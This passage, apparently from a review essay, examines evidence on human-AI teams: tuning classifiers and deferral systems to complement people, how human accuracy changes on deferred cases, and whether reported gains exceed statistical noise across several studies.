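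If the rise is real, it needs explaining, because the team-trained model gave much worse advice on objects. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the model helped with the objects that are hard to recognize. The workers who received its advice may also have been slightly better at the task, which is hard to rule out because nobody measured their unaided accuracy beforehand. If a difference in skill accounted for all 4 points on objects and was equally large on dogs, the model's contribution on dogs would fall from 9 points to 5.

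### Changing the balance of errors

Other live studies have adapted a detector to its users more simply, by moving the cutoff at which it reports a detection. This trades missed detections for false alarms, or the reverse, so developers need to know only which kind of mistake users make more often or find harder to correct. A team loss takes account of how people do on individual training cases, so it can also change which cases within a class the model gets right. Moving a cutoff requires no retraining, so any benefit is available with a standard model.

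*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports research on Alzheimer's disease. Players watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judge whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Each player labelled 20 practice videos, then 40 without help, 40 with an assistant and immediate feedback, and 40 with the assistant but no feedback. (The abstract gives 150 trials per player, but these stages add up to 140.) Half the videos showed stalls.

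The assistant was simulated. It was right on 75% of videos for every group of players, but its mistakes differed between groups. The last two columns compare the stages without feedback.

| Assistant | Right on flowing vessels | Right on stalled vessels | Players alone | Players with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 72% |
| Few false alarms | 95% | 55% | 66% | 72% |
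| Few missed stalls | 55% | 95% | 68% | 77% |

Without help, players recognized 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls, so the assistant that rarely missed a stall complemented them best. Players with this assistant improved by 9 points, and the other groups by 6. They rejected about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations, while players whose assistant rarely raised false alarms rejected about half. Their accuracy on flowing vessels rose slightly, from 77% to 81%, although the assistant was wrong on almost half of them. As with the objects in the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, bad advice did little damage where people were already competent.

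Overall, the difference between the three groups was far from significant (p = 0.55), though the study had little chance of detecting a difference of this size. Inkpen and colleagues base their case for tuning mainly on 33 players with middling skill. In this subgroup, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the assistant that rarely missed stalls, and by about 4 points with each of the others. Only eight players account for the 10-point rise. The significant result for this subgroup (p = 0.043) compares the groups' accuracy across both stages combined, which includes the slight lead these eight players started with.

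The advantage also depends on the equal mix of flowing and stalled videos. In the ordinary game, players see about four flowing vessels for every stalled one. If their accuracy on each kind stayed the same, players with either of the two lopsided assistants would be right on about 79% of videos in that game. If missed stalls matter more to the researchers than false alarms, the cutoff should reflect that as well as the players' weaknesses.

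When asked how they had used the assistant, 19 of the 58 players said they consulted or followed it when unsure, as Mahmood and colleagues assumed users would. Ten used it as a reason to check their answer, six ignored it and five mainly checked the videos it flagged as stalled. A training loss based on confidence may therefore model only some users' behaviour well.

### A test with working annotators

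*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied 78 professional data annotators who drew boxes around faces so that software could blur them. One missed face can reveal a person's identity, so the annotators had to check every frame. They worked on 24 half-minute videos, either without AI or with boxes already drawn by a system. The "restrained" system showed only high-confidence detections, while the "zealous" one also showed very low-confidence ones.

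Deleting a wrongly drawn track takes two clicks, but adding a missing face can mean adjusting a box through many frames. Xu and colleagues therefore expected annotators to work faster with a system that drew too many boxes. They measured quality with F1, which combines the share of drawn boxes that are correct with the share of faces that have a box (recall).

| Method | System alone, F1 | With annotator, F1 | Hours per video |
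|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

The zealous system performed worse on its own but saved annotators about 11 minutes per video compared with the restrained one. Final F1 scores were almost identical with the two systems, but recall was significantly higher with the zealous one. The main benefit was therefore the time saved, which F1 doesn't measure. In a second stage, all the annotators worked on 12 new videos without AI. Those who had used the restrained system were slower than the other two groups and had lower recall than those who had used the zealous one.

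However, the two systems differed in more than their cutoff. They used the same face detector but different software to follow each face from frame to frame. The restrained system used an existing tracker designed to work without people. For the zealous system, Xu and colleagues watched annotators at work and then built their own tracker, which removed duplicate boxes and very short tracks. Some of the saved time may come from this cleaner output. Xu and colleagues also derived the correct boxes from the participants' work, with an expert's review, although they drew equally on manual and AI-assisted submissions to avoid favouring either.

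Vodrahalli and colleagues came closer to training on a team objective, but they optimized only the confidence that people saw. They chose two numbers, α and β, to make the final human answers as accurate as possible according to their model of the user. If A is the original confidence on a log-odds scale, where 0 means 50%, the displayed confidence in the recommended answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(α × |A| + β)))

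With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence is unchanged, and with β = 1 it is never below 73%. Changing the display can't make a model specialize. The "AI" advice in the experiments was the average answer of earlier participants, so the results are evidence about how people read confidence values, not about how to train a classifier.

### How ordinary teams perform

Adding a person to a model often lowers accuracy, as it did with the standard model in the dog experiment. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.64 on the standardized scale that *AutoAnalysis* also uses, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. In decision tasks, the shortfall was 0.27.

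The result depended strongly on whether the AI or the human was better alone. Teams did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, but beat the human by 0.46 when the human was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow advice. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% at classifying birds. The team's 9-point gain over people alone on birds is larger than the gain over the better member in the dog experiment, and it came from ordinary advice.

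The results of Mahmood and colleagues can be placed roughly on the same standardized scale. With 18 images per worker, chance alone spreads individual scores by about 10 or 11 points, and real differences in skill would widen the spread. The team with the standard model scored 5 points below that model alone, or at most about 0.45 below on the standardized scale, which is close to the average for teams in which the AI is the better member. The team with the team-trained model scored 2 points above the standard model alone, or at most about 0.2. This is better than the average team's result, but many experiments with ordinary models have had results as good or better.

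The usual measure can also overstate the benefit of team training. Vaccaro and colleagues compare a team with the AI it actually used. By that measure, the team with the team-trained model outperformed its better member by 8 points instead of 2, because team training had made the model itself less accurate.

### Tests in professional use

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published live test of a team-trained classifier in clinical or other professional use. Xu and colleagues studied professional annotators doing realistic work, but the systems used hand-chosen cutoffs and trackers rather than a team loss. Recent experiments with agents trained to cooperate address a different problem. In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people played a cooking game with an agent trained to adapt to its partner and with a comparison agent, PACE. Players reported less time pressure with the first agent, and its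 performance improved over successive rounds while PACE's stayed fairly flat. The experiment measured coordination over many moves, so it provides little evidence about whether retraining a classifier improves individual decisions.

It isn't clear whether professionals would gain more or less than the online workers did. *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI, found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so experiments with crowdworkers may understate the gain. But the nine most skilled players in the Stall Catchers study averaged 88% both with and without the assistant, whichever mistakes it made. A specialist who is much more accurate than the model may gain little from its advice, unless the model is good at the few cases the specialist gets wrong.

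## Do people stay as accurate on the cases a system defers to them?

The workers who received advice in the dog experiment saw every image. Under deferral, people see only the cases that the system picks for them, and experiments with synthetic or replayed answers assume that this selection doesn't affect their accuracy. In the deferral loss, the human's chance of error on a case is p_h(x), which depends only on the input x. A fuller version would be

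p_h(x, S, u, t)

where S is the set of other cases the person receives, u is whatever the system tells them about the case, and t is how far they are into a session. The rejector determines S, so a developer who changes the rejector may also change the errors of the human it was fitted to.

If people are d points less accurate on deferred cases than their recorded answers suggest, system accuracy falls by (1 − coverage) × d. At 90% coverage, a 10-point drop lowers system accuracy by one point. That is more than the largest lead, 0.8 points, that any team-trained method had over the simple rules on the nine tasks with recorded answers.

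### People who received delegated images

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tested deferral live with 196 online participants. The images came from ImageNet-16H, at the second-highest noise level. The system chose which images to delegate by comparing confidence.

Each participant classified 20 images. One group received images that the system had delegated and was told so. A second group received delegated images without being told, and a third received random test images. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction with the task and their self-efficacy (their belief that they could do it well).

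| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Self-efficacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated images, told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Delegated images, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The model would have been right on 60% of the delegated images. Combining the first group's answers on these images with the model's answers on the rest gives a team accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the model alone, a routing gain of 4.2 points with live participants. The accuracies imply that the system delegated about 17% of the test images.

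The system delegated images that it predicted people would recognize, so the first two groups had easier images than the third. The 17-point difference between the first and third groups therefore doesn't show that delegation makes people more accurate. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to higher self-efficacy, but they measured self-efficacy after the task, when people may have felt capable because they had just recognized most of their images. The higher satisfaction may have the same cause, though an employer might value it anyway.

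Only the first two groups worked on the same kind of images, and their accuracies differed by 0.8 points. If the groups were of similar size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to 5 points better for people who knew about the delegation. At a deferral rate of 17%, a difference anywhere in that range would change system accuracy by less than a point.

Both groups received only delegated images, so comparing them doesn't test whether the selection itself affects accuracy. People in the third group would have seen three or four delegated images each, mixed in with the others. Comparing the groups on those images would test the assumption directly, but the published results don't include it.

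### Telling people about the deferral

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, varied what people knew about each deferred case. People decided whether a photograph from an automatic wildlife camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system deferred about 1% of photographs, those for which an already trained model's score fell between two cutoffs.

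In the experiment, 198 online participants each judged 80 deferred photographs. For a quarter of the photographs they saw only a notice that the model had deferred, for another quarter only the model's prediction, for another both, and for the rest neither. The last two accuracies in the table are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

| Information shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
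| Neither | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | About 56.5% |
| Both | About 59% |

A person can therefore be more or less accurate on similar photographs depending on what the system displays. One remedy is to show the deferral notice but hide the prediction, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points over showing nothing when tested with people.

The model's predictions did harm because people had trouble with the same photographs as the model. Without seeing a prediction, people were right about 66% of the time on photographs the model got right and about 50% of the time on those it got wrong. Showing them only the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

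Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, which exaggerates the harm from showing its predictions. The model was right on 57.7% of all the deferred photographs. If correct and incorrect predictions had the same effects across that full set, showing them would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. Showing predictions would start to help once the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred cases.

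They suggest that the notice helped because people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people took. The benefit may also depend on showing the notice on only some photographs. Participants saw it on half of theirs, so it could mark those as deserving extra care. In ordinary use people see only deferred photographs, and a notice on all of them might soon lose its effect. That would fit the small difference that Hemmer and colleagues found when people knew that the system had delegated all their images, although their interval is wide enough to include a 3.5-point benefit.

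At a deferral rate of 1%, a 3.5-point improvement adds only 0.035 points to system accuracy, or 35 more correct decisions per 100,000 photographs.

### Too many cases of one class

Neither experiment varied the mix of classes that people received. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Too Much of the Same*, after finding that deferral methods hand people a larger share of the cases from the class that is rare in the training data. A model tends to be less sure about a class when it has seen few examples of it, so it defers those cases more often.

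One study tested three deferral methods on a set of chest X-rays: a confidence threshold, confidence comparison and the realizable surrogate. Only 3.2% of the training cases had pneumothorax. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred only about 10% of all cases, but between 38% and 48% of the pneumothorax cases.

If pneumothorax is as rare in the test set as in training, it would appear in roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays. Radiologists would still see mostly X-rays without it, but the deferred set would be more balanced than the original one.

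Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class from the training data of three other collections to produce more extreme sets. The table shows how that class's share of deferred cases changed at 90% coverage.

| Data | Realizable surrogate | Confidence threshold | Confidence comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 51% → 90% | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% |
| HateSpeech | 47% → 93% | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% |
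| CIFAR-10H | 6% → 30% | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% |

In these tests, the class was rare in training but remained common among the cases the system handled. This could happen if, for instance, a developer trained a model on data from one hospital and used it in another, but the 90% shares don't apply to deferral in general.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 online participants to each classify 150 galaxy images as "smooth" or "non-smooth". Participants knew that a model had passed the images to them, but they weren't told the proportion of smooth galaxies and received no feedback. They were randomly assigned to a set that was balanced, 90% smooth or 90% non-smooth. All three sets drew on the same 135 images of each class, so a difference in accuracy can't come from one group seeing different kinds of smooth galaxy.

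| Set | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | 65% | 66% |

The accuracies of 78% and 65% on non-smooth galaxies are derived from the overall averages. People did worse on whichever class made up most of their set and better on the other. The interaction between set and class was significant (p < 0.001), but the main effect of the set was not (p = 0.735).

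These two results are compatible because the statistical model gives both classes equal weight. With equal weights, accuracy is 75% in the balanced set, 74% in the mostly smooth set and 72% in the mostly non-smooth set. People remained about as good at telling the two classes apart, as measured by d′, a standard measure that separates this ability from any bias towards one answer. Calculated from the group averages, d′ is about 1.4 in the first two sets and 1.2 in the third.

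The main change was that people's answers moved towards an even split. When 90% of the images were smooth, people called 57% of the whole set smooth, compared with the 67% expected from the accuracies on the balanced set. When only 10% were smooth, they called 39% smooth, compared with an expected 27%.

### Why people leaned towards an even split

Pesenti and colleagues favour the test-taker's effect as an explanation. Students who have marked "B" several times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may start to doubt a correct "B", because they expect the right answers to vary. The results do not fit the better-known prevalence effect, in which people searching for something, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, miss it more often when it is rare. That effect would have lowered accuracy on the rare class.

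Participants' switches from one answer to the other provide further evidence for the test-taker's effect. In the lopsided sets, but not in the balanced one, a switch was less likely to be right after a long run of identical answers.

This analysis is weak evidence, because the same pattern would appear if people judged every image independently. In the mostly smooth set, long runs are usually runs of "smooth", and most switches to "non-smooth" are wrong because so few galaxies are non-smooth. If people judged independently at the measured accuracies, a switch would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and 27% after ten identical ones. The overall shift towards an even split is better evidence that people expected a balanced set.

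Accuracy also stayed flat across the three blocks of 50 images, so participants neither tired measurably nor adapted to the mix of images. They had little chance to learn what the mix was because they received no feedback.

Professionals who get feedback and have long experience of a task might behave differently. In mammography, where cancers are rare, researchers have found the prevalence effect rather than its opposite. In the UK screening example, deferral would more than triple the share of cancers among the cases a reader sees. If the prevalence effect applies, readers might miss fewer of those cancers than their recorded answers suggest.

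### What the shift costs a team

The sets contain different proportions of an easier and a harder class, so the drop from 75% to 65% combines a change in the mix with a change in people's accuracy on each class. To isolate the second change, we can apply the per-class accuracies from the balanced set to each unbalanced mix and compare the result with people's actual accuracy.

| Set | Expected from balanced accuracies | Observed | Drop | Cost to system accuracy at 10% deferral |
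|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 78% = 73% | 65% | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| 90% non-smooth | 0.1 × 72% + 0.9 × 78% = 77% | 66% | 11 points | 1.1 points |

The loss is close to one point of system accuracy, but that could still remove much of the gain from routing cases to people. If a system defers a tenth of its cases and the model would have been right on 60% of them, a person who is right on 73% of them adds 1.3 points to system accuracy, while one who is right on 65% adds only 0.5.

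A drop in human accuracy on deferred cases would affect the training gain less, because that gain compares two teams that both defer to people. On the galaxies, the realizable surrogate and the confidence threshold deferred almost equally lopsided sets of images, so a drop would lower both teams' accuracy by about the same amount. Confidence comparison deferred a less lopsided set, with 67% of images from the scarce class, so it might do better relative to the other two methods in live use than in a replay. It is unknown how far people's accuracy drops with that mix.

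A shift of one point is probably near the upper end for a task like this, because the experiment imposed a 90/10 mix that the methods reached only after severe changes to the training data. But the images were less ambiguous than those a system would defer in practice. Pesenti and colleagues started with images that the realizable surrogate had deferred, removed poor-quality and edge-on galaxies and those on which fewer than 60% of the original annotators agreed, then picked the final 270 by hand. On more ambiguous images, people might rely more on their expectations about the mix, which would make the shift larger.

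A 90/10 mix in a two-class task also shows that the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. With calibrated confidence, the cases a model is least sure about have roughly even odds of belonging to either class, so a small deferred set from a balanced task shouldn't be almost all one class. If 90% of deferred galaxies are smooth, the model gives them far too low a probability of being smooth. Labelling every deferred image "smooth" would then be right 90% of the time, which is 25 percentage points above the participants' accuracy.

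### Remedies for a lopsided set

A developer could detect this fault by checking a modest sample of deferred cases against correct labels, then adjust the model's probabilities to match the true mix. Fewer cases of the scarce class would reach people, and the model would get more of them right. Pesenti and colleagues propose two other remedies but did not test them: telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, and making the deferral method account for how the mix affects human accuracy.

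Adding cases to restore the balance would give the person much more work. A set with 90 smooth and 10 non-smooth galaxies would need 80 more non-smooth ones, so the person would judge 180 images instead of 100. If this restored the accuracies of the balanced set, it would prevent about 8 mistakes among the original 100 images, or about one for every ten extra judgements.

### Accuracy that changes during a session

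People can also become less accurate as they work, whatever mix of cases they get. Mou and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which preserves the order of each annotator's answers, to compare each person's first 100 answers with their second 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 18 of the 2,571 annotators, and nine of those 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

Drops this large are rare, at 0.7% of annotators, and a few may be due to chance, but others are too abrupt to be explained that way. Annotator 454 made almost no mistakes for about 120 images, then their accuracy fell sharply. Annotator 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120, then recovered. Such lapses hardly affect a benchmark that pools everyone's answers, but they could greatly affect a system that defers to one of these people.

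Accuracy may change more when the work is longer and more demanding. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Their remedy is a rejector that accounts for time. It receives the person's position in the session and whether their most recent checked answer was right, and it keeps more cases for the model when it predicts that the person will do badly. They trained it with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three of the 18 annotators, then tested it on simulated answers and on the annotators' recorded answers. The table compares it with a rejector that ignores time.

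| Annotator | Accuracy ignoring time (simulated) | Accuracy using time (simulated) | Gain with recorded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

With 200 recorded answers per person, the first two gains were statistically significant and the third was not.

These gains overstate what an employer could expect. Mou and colleagues chose three people with striking lapses and derived the accuracy curves for training from the same 200 answers they later replayed. The system's training therefore already included annotator 1004's lapse about halfway through the session. In the simulations, withholding all feedback about the person's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from training on the curve.

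A real system would have to notice a lapse as it happened. When Mou and colleagues added an unexpected, temporary 15-point drop to annotator 454's simulated accuracy, feedback improved the result by 0.58 points. But the system gets feedback only on cases that it defers and someone later checks. Once it stops deferring to a tired person, it can't detect their recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check whether the person has recovered, though someone who is still tired may get it wrong.

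## Are the reported gains larger than the statistical noise?

On the nine tasks with recorded human answers, the largest lead of a team-trained method over the simple rules was 0.8 points. A method can lead by that much just because the test cases happen to suit it.

### How much luck a single score contains

The standard error of a measured accuracy is its typical distance from the true value. For a system with true accuracy p, tested on n randomly chosen cases, it is

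√( p × (1 − p) / n )

Mozannar and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset for testing, or 2,000 images for CIFAR-10H. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about 0.5 points. Measured scores usually fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a system that is 95% accurate could score 94% or 96%.

Smaller test sets give much noisier results. ImageNet-16H has 240 test images at each level of image noise, so the standard error at 90% accuracy is 1.9 points. COMPAS has about 200 test defendants, so the standard error at 66% accuracy is 3.3 points. All seven methods on COMPAS scored within 2 points of each other, which is less than one standard error.

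### Comparing two methods on the same cases

Researchers test the two methods on the same cases, which removes much of the noise from the difference between their scores, because a difficult image tends to lower both. If they used separate samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.4 times that of a single score.

Only the cases that exactly one method gets right can separate the two. If these make up a share d of the n test cases, the standard error of the lead is about

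√( d / n )

Suppose that on the 2,000 CIFAR-10H images, only method A is right on 30 and only method B is right on 10. Method A then leads by 20 images, or 1 point, and d, the share of images on which only one method is right, is 2%. The standard error is √(0.02 / 2,000), or 0.32 points, so the lead is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be luck. If the methods were tested on separate samples, the same lead would be only 1.5 standard errors.

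The table repeats the calculation for other datasets. The values of d are assumptions, because we can't work out how often two methods differ from their accuracy scores alone.

| Dataset | Test cases | Accuracy | Standard error of one score | Assumed d | Standard error of a paired lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 2,000 | 95% | 0.5 | 2% | 0.3 |
| HateSpeech | 5,000 | 92% | 0.4 | 5% | 0.3 |
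| Chest X-rays | 800 | 90% | 1.1 | 5% | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-16H | 240 | 90% | 1.9 | 10% | 2.0 |
| COMPAS | 200 | 66% | 3.3 | 10% | 2.2 |

A lead of one percentage point would be distinguishable from noise on the first two datasets but not on the other three. A test needs about 4 × d / lead² cases for a lead to reach two standard errors. If d is 10%, a one-point lead requires about 4,000 cases, more than three times the number of photographs in ImageNet-16H at each noise level.

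### What repeated runs measure

Researchers often repeat an experiment four or five times and report the standard deviation of the scores. The random seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training cases. If only the seed changes between runs, the standard deviation measures how much the scores vary because of randomness in training. Every run uses the same test cases, so an unrepresentative test set shifts all the scores together, and running more seeds won't reveal this.

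Mozannar and colleagues used five different random splits, which also changes the test cases. However, the splits come from one dataset, so they overlap. Five test sets that each contain 20% of the cases together cover only about 67% of them, and some cases appear in more than one set. If a method's result on each case stays the same from run to run, the five test sets carry as much information as 2.8 independent ones. Any two training sets also share about 70% of their cases.

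Five runs also give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. Even if the runs are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average extends 1.24 standard deviations on either side with five runs and 1.59 with four.

A single draw of annotators doesn't show how much accuracy varies between people. Bary and colleagues report that CIFAR-10H workers averaged 94.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Each worker labelled 200 images, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and most of the variation must come from real differences between workers. If a system gives half of its images to one worker, a typical difference in skill changes system accuracy by about 2.5 points.

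Repeated runs are more informative when researchers pair them. Bary and colleagues gave every method the same splits and annotations for each seed. They analysed the difference in accuracy within each seed to estimate how many labels learned deferral needs to beat their conformal rule. Using the difference removes random variation that the two methods share.

We can also use the overlap between splits to judge the results on the nine tasks. With the values of d in the table, the 0.8-point lead on airspace opacity has a standard error of about 0.5 points over five splits, which puts it 1.7 standard errors from zero. The average lead across the nine tasks was 0.02 points, with a standard error of about 0.3. These rough figures leave out random variation in training, but they suggest that the benchmark results are compatible with an average gain or loss of up to about 0.6 points.

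### The effect of deferral itself

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect on accuracy of having a human decide a case instead of the system's model. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the model answers and one if the human does, but a working system may record only one of them.

In their first setting, the model's answer is available for every case, as when an online platform also runs its model on the posts it sends to moderators. The average effect of deferral on the deferred cases is then

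effect = human accuracy on deferred cases − model accuracy on the same cases

The team's lead over its own model is this effect multiplied by the share of cases deferred. On HateSpeech, with the realizable surrogate at 90% coverage, the human was 29.5 points more accurate than the model on the deferred tweets. The system deferred about a tenth of all tweets, so its accuracy rose by 3 points, from 87.8% to 90.8%.

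In the second setting, the model's answers are missing for deferred cases. For example, a hospital might let a model diagnose some patients and send the rest to doctors. Here Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of the deferral threshold. Their deferral scores are almost the same, but the human decides on one side and the model decides on the other. Palomba and colleagues fit a line to the accuracy on each side, and the jump between the lines at the threshold gives the effect of deferral for borderline cases.

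The jump also shows which way to move the threshold. The system should defer more if the human is more accurate than the model on borderline cases, and less if the model is more accurate. On synthetic data with the asymmetric softmax, the human was 35.6 points less accurate than the model on borderline cases at 20% coverage and 48.5 points more accurate at 60%. The jump was not significant at 40% or 50%, and system accuracy peaked in that range.

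The estimate applies only near the threshold and assumes that human and model accuracy both change smoothly there. Palomba and colleagues note that this assumption can fail if people try harder on deferred cases. It was also doubtful on Galaxy Zoo, where most cases had nearly the same deferral score and significant jumps appeared even at made-up thresholds. On the recorded answers, most estimates from this method were not significant, partly because the test sets were small.

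In the first setting, the most accurate method on each of CIFAR-10H, HateSpeech and airspace opacity had significant positive effects at high coverage. On Galaxy Zoo, the effects at 80% and 90% coverage were 6.8 and 9.6 points, but neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Missing this strict cutoff doesn't show that an effect is zero, so Palomba and colleagues go too far in concluding that deferral would not improve on full automation there. The system's accuracy was 85.6% at 80% coverage and 84.3% with the model alone, which is compatible with a small gain or none.

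Neither method measures the gain from training, because both compare the human with the system's own model. A bad model therefore makes deferral look more valuable. On the X-rays, the asymmetric softmax at a target coverage of 80% had a deferral effect of 88.7 points because its model was wrong on almost every X-ray it deferred, but team accuracy was only 63.2%. Confidence comparison had a smaller effect, 27.1 points, and a team accuracy of 89.9%.

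### The same methods on a new split

Palomba and colleagues also report system accuracy for seven methods at the same series of target coverages. This allows a fairer comparison because every method has a choice of cutoffs. The table shows the highest accuracy that any of the five team-trained methods reached and the highest that either of the two simple rules reached.

| Data | Test cases | Best team-trained | Best simple rule | Lead, in points | Lead, in cases |
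|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10,000 | 90.0% | 85.3% | +4.7 | +470 |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,000 | 97.6% | 97.8% | −0.2 | −4 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2,000 | 85.3% | 85.6% | −0.3 | −6 |
| HateSpeech | 5,000 | 93.0% | 92.8% | +0.2 | +10 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 880 | 90.2% | 90.0% | +0.2 | +2 |

The lead on synthetic data is far too large to be due to chance. On the recorded answers, the lead ranges from −0.3 to +0.2 points, while the simple rules beat the better team member by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

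Chance differences between training runs could alone explain leads this small. The two simple rules start from standard classifiers that were trained in the same way on the same cases. On their own, these classifiers differed by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10H and HateSpeech, 0.4 on Galaxy Zoo and 0.6 on the X-rays. That difference is larger than the lead in the table on every dataset with recorded answers.

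Airspace opacity was the best candidate for a training gain in the earlier benchmark, but here the realizable surrogate's lead shrank from 0.8 points to 0.2. The surrogate also needed much more human time, because it scored best at 40% coverage. Confidence comparison scored best at 70%, where it sent about half as many X-rays to the radiologist. When both methods were at 70% coverage, confidence comparison was 2.9 points more accurate.

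Palomba and colleagues deliberately based these results on a single split, because an organization evaluating a finished system has only that system and its own test cases. Their confidence intervals therefore describe one trained system and don't include the variation from retraining it.

### Many comparisons and selected winners

If there is no real difference, about one test in 20 will still be significant at the usual 5% level. Palomba and colleagues ran 665 tests across their datasets, methods and thresholds, so they could expect about 33 false positives. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A result then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.000075, which requires an effect about four standard errors from zero instead of two.

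A correction like this doesn't prevent mistakes in comparing subgroups. Palomba and colleagues split the X-ray results by sex and concluded that deferral helps male patients but not female patients. With the realizable surrogate at 80% coverage, the effect was 26.2 points for men (p = 0.00000006) and 14.5 for women (p = 0.005). Only the effect for men passes the strict cutoff, but that doesn't show the two effects differ. The p-values imply standard errors of about 5 points each, so the difference of 11.7 points has a standard error of about 7 and a p-value of about 0.10.

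Readers have to adjust for the number of comparisons across the nine tasks themselves. Even if team training made no difference on any task, the largest of nine independent leads would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching 1.7 standard errors.

Picking the best of several methods also inflates its score. If five methods are equally accurate and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be 1.2 points too high on average. With ten methods, it will be 1.5 points too high. Scores on the same test cases are not independent, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still favours the approach with more versions in the comparison.

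Choosing the best epoch or threshold on the test data carries the same risk. Choosing on validation data avoids biasing the test score, but the choice may still be poor when the validation set is small. For example, an accuracy of 90% on the 120 validation images for each noise level of ImageNet-16H has a standard error of 2.7 points.

### Counting people, cases and models

A live study has several sources of noise, and a large number of answers reduces only some of them. Suppose two groups of P people each give k answers, and the experimenter trains M networks with each method. If the two groups see equally difficult cases, the standard error of the difference between the groups is roughly

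√( 2 × ( v_model / M + v_person / P + v_answer / (P × k) ) )

Here v_model is the variance in team accuracy between networks trained in the same way, v_person is the variance in skill between people, and v_answer is the variance due to randomness in a single answer.

In the dog experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, 130 workers each classified 18 images, with one network from each of the two training methods. A single answer has a standard deviation of about 45 points. If workers' skill has a standard deviation of 8 points and the two groups were equal in size, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.3 points, not counting variation between networks. The 7-point gain would be three times that standard error.

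If team accuracy also varied by 2 points from one network to the next, the standard error would rise to 3.7 points, and the gain would be only 1.9 times the standard error. Recruiting more workers could not lower the standard error below 2.8 points, but training five networks with each method and dividing the same workers among them would lower it to 2.7.

The number of distinct images also matters. Thousands of answers about a few dozen images are good evidence of which model is better for those images, but a different model might be better for others. A live study should therefore state how many people, distinct cases and trained models it used, and its analysis should account for variation in all three.

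### A dozen studies side by side

The table sets out twelve studies from 2020 to 2026. A positive number favours the team-trained or newly proposed method.

| Study | Human | Compared with | Lead, in points | Repetition and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag (2020) | Synthetic, two groups | Confidence comparison | +6.4 | 200 datasets, 95% interval 3.7 to 9.1 |
| Bansal and colleagues (2021) | Simulated rational user | Standard model | −0.08 to −0.02 in utility, real datasets | 50 splits |
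| Mozannar and colleagues (2023) | Synthetic, CIFAR-K with K = 5 | Confidence threshold | +4.8 | 5 splits, no interval |
| Palomba and colleagues (2024) | Synthetic | Better simple rule | +4.7 | 1 split, no interval for the lead |
| Mao and colleagues (2025) | Synthetic, two experts | Earlier deferral losses | +0.2 to +0.5 | 4 image collections |
| Wilder and colleagues (2020) | Replayed answers | Separately trained version | 0.03 to 39% less total loss | Tests, significant for galaxies, mixed for slides |
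| Gao and colleagues (2023) | Replayed answers | Two-stage team | About +3 in reward, at a fee of 0.1 | About 300 test passages |
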